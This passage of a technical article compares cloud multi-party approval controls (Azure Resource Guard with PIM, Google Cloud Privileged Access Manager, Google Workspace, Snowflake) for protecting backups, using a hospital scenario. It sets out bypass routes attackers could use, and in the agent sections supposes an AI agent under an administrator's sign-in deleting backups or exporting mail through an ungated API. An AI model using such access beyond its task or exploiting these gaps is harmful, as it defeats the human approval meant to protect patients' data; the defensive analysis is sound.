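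Requiring approval for restores could slow the hospital's recovery from an attack, which is presumably why Microsoft leaves the setting off. However, the approval gives the administrator a role for a period, so one approval can cover many restores. This is true even without the preview feature Microsoft added in 2026, which restores up to 100 virtual machines in a single operation. The delay is probably worth accepting for an organization that has confidential records and an approver who can be reached at night. A company whose only approver might be unreachable should leave the setting off or find a second approver first.

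### Reducing backup retention, step by step

Suppose the hospital keeps daily backups of its patient-record servers for 90 days in a Recovery Services vault, and the backup administrator wants to reduce this to 30 days to save on storage costs. An attacker who had been corrupting records for a month might also want shorter retention, because cutting it to a week would delete every clean copy while the backup system continued to run normally.

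Well before any request, the security administrator uses PIM to make the backup administrator eligible for the Backup MUA Operator role on the guard and sets how long that eligibility lasts. Eligibility allows the backup administrator to request the role later but does not itself grant access.

The security administrator must then open the role's settings, select "Require approval to activate" and name the approvers. Otherwise, PIM approves every request automatically, according to Microsoft's configuration guide. The backup administrator still has to activate the role, so the process looks much the same to them, but no second person takes part. The same settings can require multi-factor authentication and a ticket number.

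When the backup administrator needs the role, they open PIM, find it under "My roles" and select "Activate". PIM sends the request to the approver, who finds it under "Approve requests" and accepts or rejects it. A careful approver would check the ticket and, as on AWS, phone the administrator.

After approval, PIM emails the administrator and the role takes effect for the period requested. The administrator opens the backup policy and changes 90 days to 30. If the guard is in another tenant, the administrator must also sign in to that tenant, and a program making the same change must get a token from it and send the token with the call. Resource Manager finds the required permissions on both the vault and the guard and accepts the change.

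Immutability can still block the change, because an immutable vault rejects any reduction in retention, whatever role the caller holds on the guard. If the setting is unlocked, the administrator can use the Operator role to disable immutability, which is also a critical operation, and then reduce the retention. If it is locked, no approval can override it, and the hospital must keep paying for the longer retention until the backups expire.

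PIM withdraws the role at the end of the period. If a customer doesn't use PIM, the security administrator grants the role by hand and must remember to remove it. If they forget, the backup administrator keeps access to the guard, and anyone who steals the backup administrator's account can delete backups without a second person's approval. Microsoft recommends using PIM, with start and end dates on every assignment and periodic reviews of active assignments.

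The role stays active for the full approved period, even after the administrator has made the change. If that period is four hours and the retention cut takes five minutes, the administrator can use the remaining time for any other critical operation on any vault they manage that uses the same guard. They could delete every backup of the patient records under an approval given to save on storage. Short periods and separate guards for production and test vaults reduce this danger.

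Deletions on Backup vaults have an extra step. Before deleting through the command line, the caller runs the unlock command and names the resource to delete. Microsoft describes the underlying permission as one that "unlocks the next delete critical operation". The extra step might stop a faulty script from deleting the wrong item, but the same caller unlocks the deletion and carries it out, and no approver sees the resource's name.

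### Why Operator is safer than Contributor

The Contributor, Backup MUA Admin and Backup MUA Operator roles each allow a person to pass the guard. For temporary access, Microsoft recommends granting only Backup MUA Operator, because the other two also let their holder delete the guard. Backup MUA Operator permits critical operations on the vaults but no changes to the guard.

Microsoft mentions the danger of someone deleting the guard, but editing its list of exempt operations could be worse because the change is less noticeable. Contributor is Azure's general role for managing a resource, so its holder can normally edit the guard's settings, including that list. An attacker who obtained the role for an hour could exempt backup deletion, let the role expire, and delete the backups a week later with ordinary vault permissions, and the approval log would show one activation that ended on time.

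In its launch announcements for the two kinds of vault, Microsoft told the backup administrator to obtain Contributor, the riskier role. The PowerShell reference for the unlock command still gives that instruction.

Microsoft's current configuration guide has a more serious error. Its instructions for Backup vaults tell the security administrator to make the backup administrator eligible for the Backup MUA Operator role, but then to set up approvers for the Contributor role. PIM keeps separate settings for each role, so a customer who followed these steps would have approvers on a role nobody was using, while requests for the Operator role could be granted without approval. The instructions for Recovery Services vaults name the right role in both places. Anyone who has followed the Backup vault instructions should check which role has the approvers, then make a test request to see whether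 it waits for approval.

### One approval is enough

Multi-user authorization requires only two people. Microsoft's conceptual guide describes one for the vault and one for the guard, and its training page refers to "two separate administrators". The security administrator may name several approvers in PIM, but as of 2025 a single approval was enough to activate the role, and PIM offered no way to require more than one (in M-of-N terms, M was always one).

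PIM let customers choose individual users or groups as approvers, and nobody could approve their own request. If no approver responded within 24 hours, the requester had to submit a new request. Customers could not change this limit. A role could stay active for up to 24 hours. The limits were the same in 2025, and customers should check them in the role's settings before writing an emergency procedure that depends on them.

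Naming more approvers makes a request more likely to get an answer but also gives an attacker more accounts to target. As with the AWS teams, assume each approver has a 0.8 probability of responding in time and a 0.05 probability of having an account controlled by an attacker. With N approvers, the chance that at least one responds in time is 1 − 0.2^N, and the chance that the attacker controls at least one account is 1 − 0.95^N.

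| Approvers named in PIM | At least one responds in time | Attacker controls at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% |

With three approvers, the attacker's chance is about twenty times the 0.73% for an AWS team that requires two votes out of three. In both cases the attacker also needs an account that can make the request. By these figures, a short list of approvers, perhaps two or three people with strongly protected accounts, is safer for Azure than a large group in which anyone may approve.

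Anyone who can assign roles on the guard can also grant Backup MUA Operator directly, without a PIM request. This includes the guard's owner and anyone who inherits the right from the subscription, the Azure container that groups resources for billing and access. Their accounts therefore need protecting as well as the approvers' accounts.

A customer who wants two approvals can build a separate process, since Microsoft permits other methods of granting the role. For example, a ticketing system could wait for two approvals and then assign the role automatically. But that system would need permission to assign roles on the guard, so an attacker who took it over could assign the role without any approvals.

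Small organizations may have trouble finding two people to fill these roles. Microsoft's training page allows one person to fill several of them with a separate account for each. Separate accounts help if a thief steals one password, but they do little against a dishonest administrator or against malware on a laptop where one person uses all the accounts.

### Where to put the guard

How much protection the second permission adds depends on who else can obtain it. Microsoft compares three placements for the Resource Guard and rates their isolation as least, medium and maximum. The right-hand columns below follow from how resources inherit Azure roles from the container they are in.

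| Guard's location | Isolation | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subscription as the vault | Least | An account with rights over the vault only | An account with Contributor or Owner over the subscription |
| Another subscription in the same tenant | Medium | An owner of the vault's subscription | An administrator of the whole tenant |
| Another tenant | Maximum | An administrator of the vault's tenant | Control of an approver or guard owner in the second tenant |

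Placing the guard in the vault's own subscription is easy but often ineffective. Many backup administrators hold the Contributor role over a whole subscription, including any guard inside it, so they pass the check without asking anyone. This placement works only if the hospital has restricted its administrators' roles to particular resources.

A guard in another subscription solves that problem but doesn't protect against a takeover of the tenant. An administrator with the highest Entra role can claim authority over every subscription in the tenant and then assign any role there. The criminals in the Storm-0501 case had such an account, so a guard elsewhere in the same tenant would probably have delayed them by only minutes. *Protecting of Critical operations of backup using Azure Resource Guard*, written while the feature was in preview, notes more generally that ordinary roles and PIM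 cannot stop someone with full access to the subscription or tenant.

Microsoft recommends putting the Resource Guard in a separate tenant, where roles inherited in the production tenant have no effect. An attacker who controlled the hospital's production tenant would still need someone in the security tenant to approve a request or assign a role. AWS similarly advises putting the approval team in a separate recovery organization.

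Guest accounts can undo much of this separation. The backup administrator joins the security tenant as a guest and usually signs in with their production tenant account. An attacker who controls the production tenant can therefore probably sign in as that guest and request the role, leaving only the approver to stop them. If the approvers are also guests from the production tenant, the attacker can sign in as one of them and approve the request. The approvers and the guard's owners should have accounts that belong to the security tenant, with separate passwords and sign-in devices.

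A second tenant also takes more work. Microsoft calls this arrangement relatively difficult to test, and someone has to maintain the second tenant's accounts for years even though the hospital may use them only twice a year. If everyone with access to the second tenant left, the hospital could still make backups but could not perform critical operations on them. The hospital would be wise to keep emergency sign-in details for the second tenant in a physical safe controlled by someone other than the backup administrator.

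### Regions and Azure Government

The guard and the vault must be in the same Azure region, so a company with vaults in Frankfurt and Dublin needs at least two guards and must keep their roles and exemptions consistent. This arrangement avoids AWS's dependence on a single region for every approval team. A fault in Dublin might affect both the guard and the vault there, but Frankfurt's guard would not depend on Dublin.

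Microsoft's documentation does not make clear whether the feature is available in Azure Government, the separate cloud for US public bodies. The configuration guide lists availability in "all global Azure regions", while Microsoft's *Tutorial* has "all public Azure regions". Microsoft often uses "public" to distinguish its commercial cloud from separate clouds such as Azure Government, so neither phrase confirms that Azure Government is included. The documentation for Azure in China describes multi-user authorization, but Microsoft warns that its release notes there may not match what is actually in service. A US agency can find out by trying to create a guard in its own region and testing whether it blocks a protected operation.

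### Programs and AI agents as requesters

Azure's approval process is designed for human requesters, but programs normally call Azure as service principals, which are Entra identities for software. Microsoft's training page recommends giving automated backup jobs the Backup Operator role on the vault, a role that cannot delete backup data, and reserving the Backup Contributor role for two named people who submit requests. The page allows a service principal to hold the Reader role on the Resource Guard, but that role is not enough to pass the guard's authorization check.

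As of 2025, a service principal could not be made eligible for a role in PIM, so it could not activate one. The same applied to managed identities, which are service principals that Azure creates and manages for programs running on it. It probably also applies to Entra agent identities, which Microsoft issues to individual AI agents, because they are also a kind of service principal. An administrator could instead use PIM to give such an identity an active assignment, which takes effect without activation, and set an end date for it.

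A program can therefore pass the guard, but only if the security administrator grants it the Operator role in advance. No approver then reviews the program's requests, so the administrator's decision to grant the role is the only human check. If the grant has no end date, the guard no longer restrains that program. It is safer for the administrator to assign the role for an hour when a planned job needs it, and then let it expire.

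A guard in another tenant adds a further obstacle. Microsoft's *Azure resource management fundamentals* explains that a caller must have an account in the tenant of the resource it manages. A program in the hospital's production tenant would therefore need an identity that the security tenant also recognizes, and a token from the security tenant. Microsoft's PowerShell examples show a script obtaining such a token and passing it to the unlock command, so a caller with suitable accounts in both tenants can automate this process.

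When an AI agent works under a person's sign-in, however, Azure checks that person's roles. Suppose the hospital's backup administrator activates the Operator role for four hours to shorten retention while a coding agent is running under her account. For those four hours, the agent can delete backups in any attached vault where she can. The approver agreed to give her the role and may not have known about the agent. If the guard is in another tenant, the agent also needs a token from that tenant, but once she has signed in there, the agent may be able to get one with a single command.

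## Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager

With Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager, a customer takes a powerful role away from the people who held it permanently and lets them request it back for a limited time, with or without an approver. A hospital can use this to require approval before anyone deletes a production database. AWS Multi-party approval and Azure's Resource Guard cannot do this because, unlike Privileged Access Manager, each gates only a fixed list of operations, nearly all of them on backups. The nearest equivalent on Azure is PIM, the service through which a backup administrator requests a role on the Resource Guard.

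The forerunner of Privileged Access Manager was JIT Access, an open-source tool that customers could run themselves by 2023. It granted roles temporarily by attaching conditions to them. The consultancy Theodo says customers who run such a tool have to secure an application that controls access to their projects, and that Google's audit logs do not collect the application's logs by default. Theodo also says the tool could not handle approvals, although version 1.2 of JIT Access did offer them. Privileged Access Manager entered preview on 8 May 2024 and became generally available on 16 September 2024, according to Google Cloud's *IAM release notes* (2026).

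### Entitlements and grants

An administrator first writes an entitlement, a rule that sets who may request access, which roles they can get on which resources, the maximum duration, and whose approval they need. A grant is one request against an entitlement. Google calls the request a grant as soon as someone submits it, so a grant can exist without anyone having received access.

Suppose the hospital writes an entitlement that lets its database engineers request an administrator role on the patient-records project for up to two hours, subject to a security lead's approval. An engineer who needs the role for 45 minutes on Tuesday creates a grant. Another engineer who needs it on Thursday creates a second grant under the same entitlement.

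Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* gave these limits in May 2026:

| Part of the entitlement | What the administrator can set |
|---|---|
| Resource | A project, a folder (which groups projects) or the whole organization |
| Roles | Up to 30, each with optional conditions |
| Requesters | Up to 20 entries, each a person, a program or a group |
| Maximum duration | Between 30 minutes and seven days |
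| Requester's justification | Required or optional |
| Approvers | None, or up to 20 entries per approval level |

A group counts as one entry regardless of how many members it has. If a group is a requester, any member can request the role, but only the member who requested it receives it. If a group is an approver, any member can approve, so whoever manages the group's membership can add an approver without changing the entitlement. Google also accepts an entire Workspace domain as an approver, in which case an attacker could use almost any employee's account to approve a request.

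Entitlements cannot include Google's oldest and broadest roles (Owner, Editor and Viewer), but they can include the newer Admin, Writer and Reader roles. Google advises against including roles meant for its own service agents, because some are very powerful and their permissions can change without notice. An approver who agreed to a request for one of these roles could not be sure what the requester would be able to do.

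### From request to expiry

The engineer finds the entitlement on the Privileged Access Manager page, enters a duration and a justification, and submits the request. She needs no permission beyond being on the entitlement's list of requesters, according to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager permissions and setup*. If the entitlement requires approval, the grant waits and Google emails the approvers. They see the requester, the duration and the justification. Google, like AWS and Azure, does not check whether the justification is true.

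An approver then accepts or rejects the request, and can't reverse the decision. After approval, Privileged Access Manager adds the role to the access policy of the project, folder or organization, with a condition that limits it to the approved period, and removes the role when that period ends. The table follows the states in Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager*.

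| State of the grant | What has happened | Does the requester have the role? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval awaited | The approvers have not finished deciding | No |
| Scheduled | The role will start at a chosen time, if any approvals arrive by then | No |
| Activating | Google is adding the role | Not yet |
| Active | Google has added the role | Yes |
| Activation failed | Google could not add the role, and will not retry | No |
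| Denied | An approver rejected the request | No |
| Expired | The approvals did not arrive in time | No |
| Withdrawn | The requester cancelled the request or gave up the role | No |
| Revoked | Someone with authority over the grant ended it | No |
| Ended | The approved period ran out | No |

There are also brief "withdrawing" and "revoking" states while Google removes the role. An engineer who still needs access after a request expires or is denied must submit a new one.

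Approvers have 24 hours after a request to decide. If the engineer schedules the role for later, which she can do up to seven days ahead, they have until the scheduled start instead, which may be several days or only an hour away. The role may therefore become active up to a week after they approve it, when the reason for it may no longer apply. The engineer can withdraw a scheduled request, and an administrator with the right permission can revoke it.

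An engineer can also withdraw from a role that is already active. If an engineer approved for two hours finishes the job in ten minutes, giving up the role at once leaves a thief less time to use it. An engineer who forgets to do this keeps the role until the approved period ends, when it expires automatically.

Access changes take time to spread through Google's systems, so an engineer can still get permission errors after a grant becomes active. A program that uses a new role immediately must be ready to retry. The delay is more worrying when an administrator revokes an attacker's role, because the attacker may be able to use it for a little longer.

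A user can have up to ten open grants per entitlement, counting those that are active, scheduled or awaiting approval, but no two can have the same scope. Google deletes finished grants from Privileged Access Manager after 30 days. The audit logs keep a longer record, according to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, and investigators can use them to see who approved a role and which resources the requester could access while it was active.

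### Approval levels and the effect of one denial

An entitlement can have two approval levels, each requiring up to five approvals. Google notifies the second-level approvers only after the first level is complete. The hospital could require two database managers to agree that a job is necessary, and then a security lead to agree that it is safe. The 24 hours appear to run from the original request, so if the managers take 20 hours, the security lead has four.

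According to Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager*, requesters cannot approve their own requests, and an approver who is in both levels can approve only once. The largest possible requirement, five approvals at each level, therefore takes ten different approvers.

The one-vote rule can also block a request by accident. In a sample entitlement that Google publishes, a user named Alex is one of the first-level approvers and the only second-level approver. If Alex votes at the first level, nobody can approve at the second, and the request will presumably expire. A similar problem arises if an entitlement requires more approvals than the approving group has members. Google warns administrators about this, so the service apparently does not prevent it.

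A single denial at either level ends the request. AWS instead runs any operation that gets enough approvals, even if other approvers reject it. Suppose a thief submits a fraudulent request that needs M approvals, every approver is willing to vote, and each has an independent 50% chance of spotting the fraud and rejecting it. With one approval level on Google Cloud, the request passes only if the first M voters all approve, with probability 0.5^M. On AWS, it passes if at least M of the N approvers approve.

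| Approvals required | Fraud passes on Google Cloud | Fraud passes on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 of 5 | 25% | 81% |
| 3 of 5 | 12.5% | 50% |

Adding approvers without raising the threshold helps the thief on AWS, who then has more chances to get the required approvals. On Google Cloud, adding approvers makes no difference in this calculation, because one alert approver can stop the request by voting against it in time.

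But Google's rule also makes legitimate requests easier to block. If each approver mistakenly rejects 5% of them, a request that needs two approvals fails about 10% of the time. A hostile approver, or an attacker who controls one approver's account, could reject every request during an emergency. Thieves can also try again after a denial. If the approvers judged each attempt independently, a request with a 25% chance of passing would succeed at least once in four attempts 68% of the time. After approvers deny a suspicious request, the hospital should therefore contact the requester and, if necessary, suspend the account.

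### What needs a paid tier, and what is in preview

The basic service, with one approval per request, is generally available. Multiple approvals per request require a paid tier of Security Command Center, Google's security monitoring product. The multiple-approval feature was still in preview in September 2026, meaning that Google had released it but not yet made it generally available.

Google's changes to its documentation during the year could confuse buyers. In the January 2026 version of *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*, multiple approval levels required the Premium or Enterprise tier, activated for the whole organization. By May, Google had removed the mention of organization-wide activation from that guide. In August, Google described multiple approvals in its overview without mentioning a tier or a preview.

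Google Cloud's *View, update, and delete entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*, as of September, requires the Premium or Enterprise tier of Security Command Center for a second approval level or for more than one approval at any level, and labels the feature a preview. Google Cloud's tier comparison from the same month still requires organization-level activation for the Privileged Access Manager features that come with Security Command Center. It also marks the Enterprise tier as deprecated, so a new customer should plan on Premium, activated for the whole organization.

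| Feature | Paid tier | Latest documented status |
|---|---|---|
| One approval per request | Not required | Generally available since September 2024 |
| Two or more approvals, or a second level | Premium or Enterprise | Preview, September 2026 |
| Scope chosen by the requester | Premium or Enterprise | Preview |
| Scheduled grants | None stated | Preview since April 2026 |
| Agent identities as requesters and approvers | None stated | Preview since April 2026 |
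| Company-wide restrictions on entitlements | None stated | Preview since August 2026 |

The free version can satisfy a two-person rule if the requester counts as one of the two. As with PIM on Azure, an attacker who has a requester's account then needs only one approver's account. By the figures used earlier to compare PIM with AWS, an attacker is about twenty times less likely to control enough accounts if two approvals from a list of three are required instead of one. That reduction is probably worth the price of the tier for the hospital's most dangerous roles, if the hospital is willing to depend on a preview feature.

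### What an approver agrees to

In Google's sample data, a user requests the Storage Admin role on a project for 45 minutes, with the justification "Renaming a file to mitigate issue #312". The role gives full control of the project's storage buckets and the files in them. Approving the request so the user can rename one file also lets them delete every file in the project that has no other protection, without further approval.

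As with a role on an Azure guard, the requester can do anything the role allows for those 45 minutes, and so can an attacker who takes over the account in that time. The audit log can show who held the role and when, but only afterwards.

Customers can limit this in three ways. The most dependable is a custom role, which contains only the permissions the customer selects. If engineers need to restart a database, the hospital can create a role that lets them restart it but not delete it. Someone has to work out which permissions each job needs, and a role that omits one will interrupt the job.

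An administrator can narrow a role further with conditions that limit it to resources with a certain name or tag, or to certain times. In one of Google's examples, a storage role can be used only from 8 a.m. to midnight. Privileged Access Manager supports only services that allow this kind of detailed control through IAM, so customers should check that it supports the services they use before relying on it.

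With the paid tier, the engineer can also narrow a request by selecting only some of the entitlement's roles and adding up to five resource filters, such as the name of a single bucket. An approver can then reject a request that is broader than its justification. A thief would request everything the entitlement allows, so this helps only if approvers expect narrow requests and check the scope.

Anyone using resource filters should test them first. In Google Cloud's sample response, the requester enters one exact resource name and one name prefix, and the resulting condition requires a resource to match both. No resource can, because the exact name does not begin with the prefix. This may only be a careless example, but if the service combines real filters the same way, the requester would receive a role that does not apply to any resource.

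Even a role with one permission on one resource lets the requester use that permission repeatedly until the grant expires. If the permission is to delete files in a bucket, the requester can delete one file or all of them. Short durations limit this less than they seem to, because a script can empty a bucket in minutes.

### Who can avoid the gate

Anyone who permanently holds the permissions that a Privileged Access Manager entitlement grants can use them without a request, including someone who inherits them from a role on the folder or organization above. Setting up an entitlement does not remove this standing access, so the hospital has to find and remove it. Google's IAM recommender, which detects excessive permissions, can help by converting permanent roles into entitlements.

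A person who can edit access policies can bypass approval by granting themselves the role directly, and might do so by accident. Since February 2026, Google has generally let users grant themselves missing permissions from an error message, though this presumably works only for people who can already edit the policy. An administrator in a hurry may find this easier than waiting for an approver.

The people who manage entitlements have this power too, since Google requires them to hold permission to change access policies. They can also weaken the approval requirement in less obvious ways. Changes to the list of approvers apply to requests that are already waiting, so an administrator could add a friend to the list to approve one of them. They could also create a second entitlement for the same role that requires no approval. On AWS, by contrast, the existing team must approve any change to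 its membership.

While a request is pending, Google prevents administrators from adding or removing approval levels or changing the number of approvals required. This stops them from lowering the threshold for that request, but not from changing the approvers.

Customers can restrict administrators further with organization policies, which apply limits across all or part of an organization. Google Cloud's *Use custom organization policies for allow policies* covers restrictions on changes to access policies. On 3 August 2026, Google added a preview of similar restrictions on how users create and modify entitlements and grants. The hospital could probably use these to forbid entitlements without approvers. Organization policy administrators could remove that restriction, so they should not also be requesters.

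Some customers deliberately let certain staff skip approval. Google suggests letting selected emergency responders activate a role immediately by giving only a justification. Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* describes this at a marketing software company, where engineers need a colleague's or manager's agreement during business hours but get full access without approval when on call. This avoids waking an approver during an outage, but a thief who steals an on-call engineer's account at night needs no one else's approval either. The hospital would therefore need someone to receive and check an alert for every emergency grant.

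Temporary roles can also become permanent. Privileged Access Manager adds entries to ordinary access policies, and someone with permission to edit those policies can alter an entry, for example by removing its time limit. Google then permanently flags the grant as externally modified. According to Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.privilegedaccessmanager.v1*, the flag means that the service can no longer reliably determine what the requester can do under that grant. Administrators can receive an email when this happens, and should treat the change as a possible attack.

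Terraform, a tool that many companies use to manage cloud settings from files, may be a more common cause. Some Terraform configurations replace the whole access policy with the version in the file. If one runs while the engineer is working, it can delete her temporary role. Google recommends Terraform's non-authoritative resources, which leave other entries unchanged.

### Protecting a project that holds backups

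Google's worked example shows how to stop one person acting alone from deleting a project that contains backups. Deleting a project also deletes its contents, so Google lets customers place a lien on a project, which blocks its deletion until someone removes the lien. Google's Backup and DR service automatically places liens on projects that contain immutable backups, and Google Cloud advises customers to protect those liens with Privileged Access Manager.

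A lien has the same weakness as the Azure locks in the Storm-0501 case, because anyone with the Owner role can remove it and then delete the project. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* separates the first step from the second in five stages, which the hospital could follow like this:

1. An administrator reviews everyone's permanent roles. She removes the Project Lien Modifier role from anyone who should not have it, and replaces Owner with Editor or a custom role that cannot change liens.
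2. She creates a custom role called Lien Administrator with a single permission, `resourcemanager.projects.updateLiens`.
3. She creates an entitlement for this role. The operations team may request it, the security leads approve, the maximum duration is one hour, and the requester must give a justification.
4. When the hospital wants to retire an old backup project, an engineer requests the role and a security lead approves it.
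5. The engineer lists the project's liens and deletes the relevant one. Privileged Access Manager removes the role when the approved time is over.

The first stage matters most because, if the administrator skips it, engineers who are already owners can still delete liens without asking, and the entitlement is only a slower way to get a permission they already have. The custom role is necessary because Privileged Access Manager cannot grant Owner. It is also a good example of a narrow role, since the security lead knows that the engineer will gain only the ability to change liens.

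Google calls this a multi-party approval workflow, although the tutorial allows a workflow with only one approval. A hospital without the paid tier can therefore follow the tutorial, but it cannot ask for a second security lead's approval.

The tutorial recommends setting up the entitlement on a folder, which saves creating one for each project, but an engineer with an approved request could then remove the lien from every project in the folder within the hour, including the production backups. The hospital could put its most important backup project in a separate folder or give it its own entitlement.

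The lien also stays removed after the engineer's one-hour role expires, so anyone with permanent permission to delete the project can do so without approval. If the hospital only needed the lien removed temporarily, someone has to restore it, ideally while the engineer still has the role. Approvers should ask whether the hospital intends to delete the project, since removing the lien is probably the only step they will be asked to approve.

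The first stage should also cover more roles than the two that Google names. A person with Security Admin or another role that can edit access policies could give themselves Project Lien Modifier and remove the lien alone. The administrator who followed the tutorial could also remove it alone, because Google requires her to hold such a role, along with Project Lien Modifier itself, for the setup. She should give up both roles when she has finished, or she will still be able to remove the lien without approval, which the entitlement was meant to prevent.

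### Programs and AI agents as requesters and approvers

Privileged Access Manager accepts programs as requesters in the same way as people. An administrator adds a service account or an agent identity to the entitlement's list of requesters, and the program can then request the role through the API. This is simpler than on Azure, where a program could not activate a role through PIM as of 2025. Google added support for agent identities to the service in preview on 22 April 2026, the same day it made the identities themselves generally available. An agent identity is a cryptographic identity for one agent and lasts only as long as the resource that hosts the agent.

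Google suggests that service accounts and agents request roles when a task needs them instead of holding them permanently. How much protection this gives depends on the entitlement. If it does not require approval, a faulty or hijacked agent can get the role whenever it asks, and the benefits are shorter access and a record of each request. If a person must approve, the agent may wait up to 24 hours, and once approved it can do anything the role permits. An agent can do a lot in an hour, so narrow roles matter even more for agents than for human requesters.

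Programs can also be approvers, but only if the customer enables a separate setting, which is off by default. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings*, someone with the PAM Settings Admin role must turn on "Enable Agent Identity and Service Account as Approvers". Folders and projects inherit the setting from the organization unless an administrator overrides it. Even with the setting on, a program becomes an approver only when an administrator names it in an entitlement.

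Google's main proposed use is checking tickets. Many companies record planned work in an IT service management system, and a program can confirm that a matching ticket exists and approve the request without making an engineer wait. But if the engineer's account can also open and authorize tickets, someone who steals the account can create the matching ticket.

Google also proposes using agents as "intelligent approvers" in multi-level approvals. An AI agent's soundness as a second party depends on how well it judges requests, but the hospital can avoid relying on it alone by making it the only first-level approver and putting a security lead at the second level. A request then needs both approvals, and the agent can deny requests that lack a ticket before they reach her. If both were approvers at a single level that required one approval, the agent could approve requests without her. The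 two-level arrangement needs the paid tier.

Google's ban on approving one's own request does not fully separate duties when the approver is a program. An engineer who can change the program's code, or sign in as its service account, could submit a request under her own name and approve it through the program's account. The hospital should give control of an approving program to people who cannot make the requests it approves.

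Administrators can quickly stop programs and agents from approving requests by turning the setting off, for example if an approving agent misbehaves. This also makes an entitlement unusable if programs are its only approvers, so a hospital that automates approval of its emergency roles should name at least one person who can also approve them.

### Government workloads

Google serves US government customers largely from its ordinary regions, with additional controls, so a service's authorization matters more to an agency than whether the service exists in a separate government cloud. Google Cloud publishes a table of services authorized under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, and at the Defense Department's impact levels, which rise with the sensitivity of the data. A service authorized at one level may not be authorized at a higher one, and some services are still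 under review. An agency should check the entry for Privileged Access Manager at its own level before relying on it, and ask Google whether the authorization covers preview features such as a second approval.

Google's Access Approval service, which handles a different form of approval, lets customers decide whether Google's staff may access their data. The 7 September entry in Google Cloud's *Access Approval* (2026) lists Privileged Access Manager as generally available. This appears to mean that Access Approval now covers data held in Privileged Access Manager, which had already been generally available for two years. The change gives an agency more control over access by Google's staff, but it does not show that Privileged Access Manager has FedRAMP or Defense Department authorization.

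## Approval of administrator actions in Google Workspace and Snowflake

Google Workspace and Snowflake both have approval gates for settings that control who can sign in and what they can access. Workspace is Google's suite of email, calendar and document services, and Snowflake is a cloud platform for storing and analysing data. Each gate covers a fixed list of administrator actions. Approvers decide on a single change, whereas in Privileged Access Manager they approve a temporary role.

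### What Google Workspace can gate

Google launched multi-party approval in Workspace in April 2024 for six settings related to signing in (Google, *Protect sensitive admin actions with multi-party approvals*, 2024). In August, it extended the feature to domain-wide delegation, which lets a program act for any user in the organization (Google, 2024). By June 2026, Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* listed 15 actions.

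| Area | Actions that can require approval | Who can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Core sign-in settings | 2-step verification; account recovery | Super administrators only |
| Programs | Domain-wide delegation | Super administrators only |
| Other security settings | Session control; Advanced Protection; login challenges; passwordless sign-in; single sign-on through another company's identity provider; access rules based on context, such as the user's device | Administrators with the right to review security actions |
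| Domains | Domain changes through the Domains API | Administrators with the right to review domain actions |
| Calendar | Sharing; general settings; third-party archiving | Administrators with the right to review calendar actions |
| Groups | Sharing | Administrators with the right to review Groups actions |
| Vault | Creating an export | Administrators with the right to review Vault actions |

Multi-party approval is available only in certain Enterprise and Education editions and is off by default. It needs at least two super administrators, who have full control of the organization's Workspace account. Since June 2025, customers have been able to choose which actions need approval and let other administrators approve some of them, according to Google's *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025). These approvers must have permission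 to make the change themselves, so they are likely to understand the setting. However, a thief who takes over an approver's account can also submit requests from it.

If an administrator at the hospital tries to switch off 2-step verification for all staff, the Admin console, Google's web page for administrators, shows a notice that another administrator must approve the change. She can add a message to the request. The approver sees who made the request, the current setting and the proposed one. After one approval, Google makes the change automatically. If nobody responds, the request expires after three days.

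While an administrator's request is waiting for approval, Google blocks any new request that conflicts with it. A forgotten request could delay an urgent correction for up to three days, unless the administrator cancels it or someone denies it. Google doesn't email approvers who get their rights through a group, so they have to check the approvals page themselves.

### Vault exports and calls from programs

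On 10 December 2025, Google (2025) extended the feature to Vault, the Workspace tool for searching and preserving an organization's messages and files, often for legal cases. An export copies everything that matches a search, which at a hospital could include years of email about patients. Nobody can undo the exposure, as with the data that the Storm-0501 criminals copied.

Google's announcement says these requests last three days, but its *Export data from Vault* says 15. A hospital with a court deadline should plan on three days.

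More seriously, the gate applies only to exports that someone starts in the Vault web interface. Google exempted exports through the Vault API to avoid disrupting customers' automation. An AI agent that uses the API can therefore export the hospital's email without approval if its account has the necessary permissions. A thief with a Vault administrator's account could probably do the same with a short script. The hospital's main defence is to limit who may export data.

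Elsewhere in Workspace, coverage of API calls depends on the action:

| Action | Does the gate cover API calls? |
|---|---|
| Single sign-on through another identity provider | Yes, if the customer turns on a separate API setting |
| Domain changes | Yes, if the customer turns on the Domains API setting |
| Vault exports | No |
| The other 12 actions | Google lists no API setting |

The separate setting for single sign-on is easy to overlook. An attacker who can redirect the hospital's sign-ins to an identity provider they control may be able to sign in as its staff. If the hospital requires approval only in the console, the attacker can try the same change through the API. Some of the other 12 actions may have no public API. Where one exists, customers should assume it bypasses approval until they have tested it.

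Programs need to recognize a pending request. When approval is on, a call to create a single sign-on profile returns an operation marked `"done": false`, with the state `awaiting-multi-party-approval`, according to Google's developer reference page *Method*. Google documents the same state for some updates to existing profiles. A program that treats any reply without an error as success would wrongly report that the new profile was working. Google's reference page for deleting a domain does not mention this state, so developers have to test what that call returns when it needs approval.

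### How a super administrator could avoid the gate

Google doesn't list turning off multi-party approval among the actions that require approval. Any super administrator can clear the box that requires approval, and Google doesn't mention needing a second person for this step. New changes then go through without approval. An attacker who controls one super administrator's account could therefore probably turn off multi-party approval and then 2-step verification.

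Creating another super administrator isn't on the list either, so the attacker could give that role to a second account and use it to approve requests from the first. Customers should test both routes and set up alerts for them. Unless Google blocks these routes in an undocumented way, the approval requirement is much better at catching mistakes and restraining administrators with narrower powers than at stopping someone who has stolen a super administrator's account.

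### What Snowflake can gate

Snowflake closes the first of these routes by requiring every approval policy to protect itself. Its Multi-party Approval became generally available on 4 August 2026, according to the release note *Aug 4, 2026* (2026). The main guide, *Multi-party Approval*, lists 13 protected operations. *Server releases and feature updates earlier in 2026* (2026) shows no later release for the feature up to 16 November.

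| Protected operation | What one person can no longer do alone |
|---|---|
| `MODIFY_MULTI_PARTY_APPROVAL` | Change the approval policy, its approvers or SAML single sign-on |
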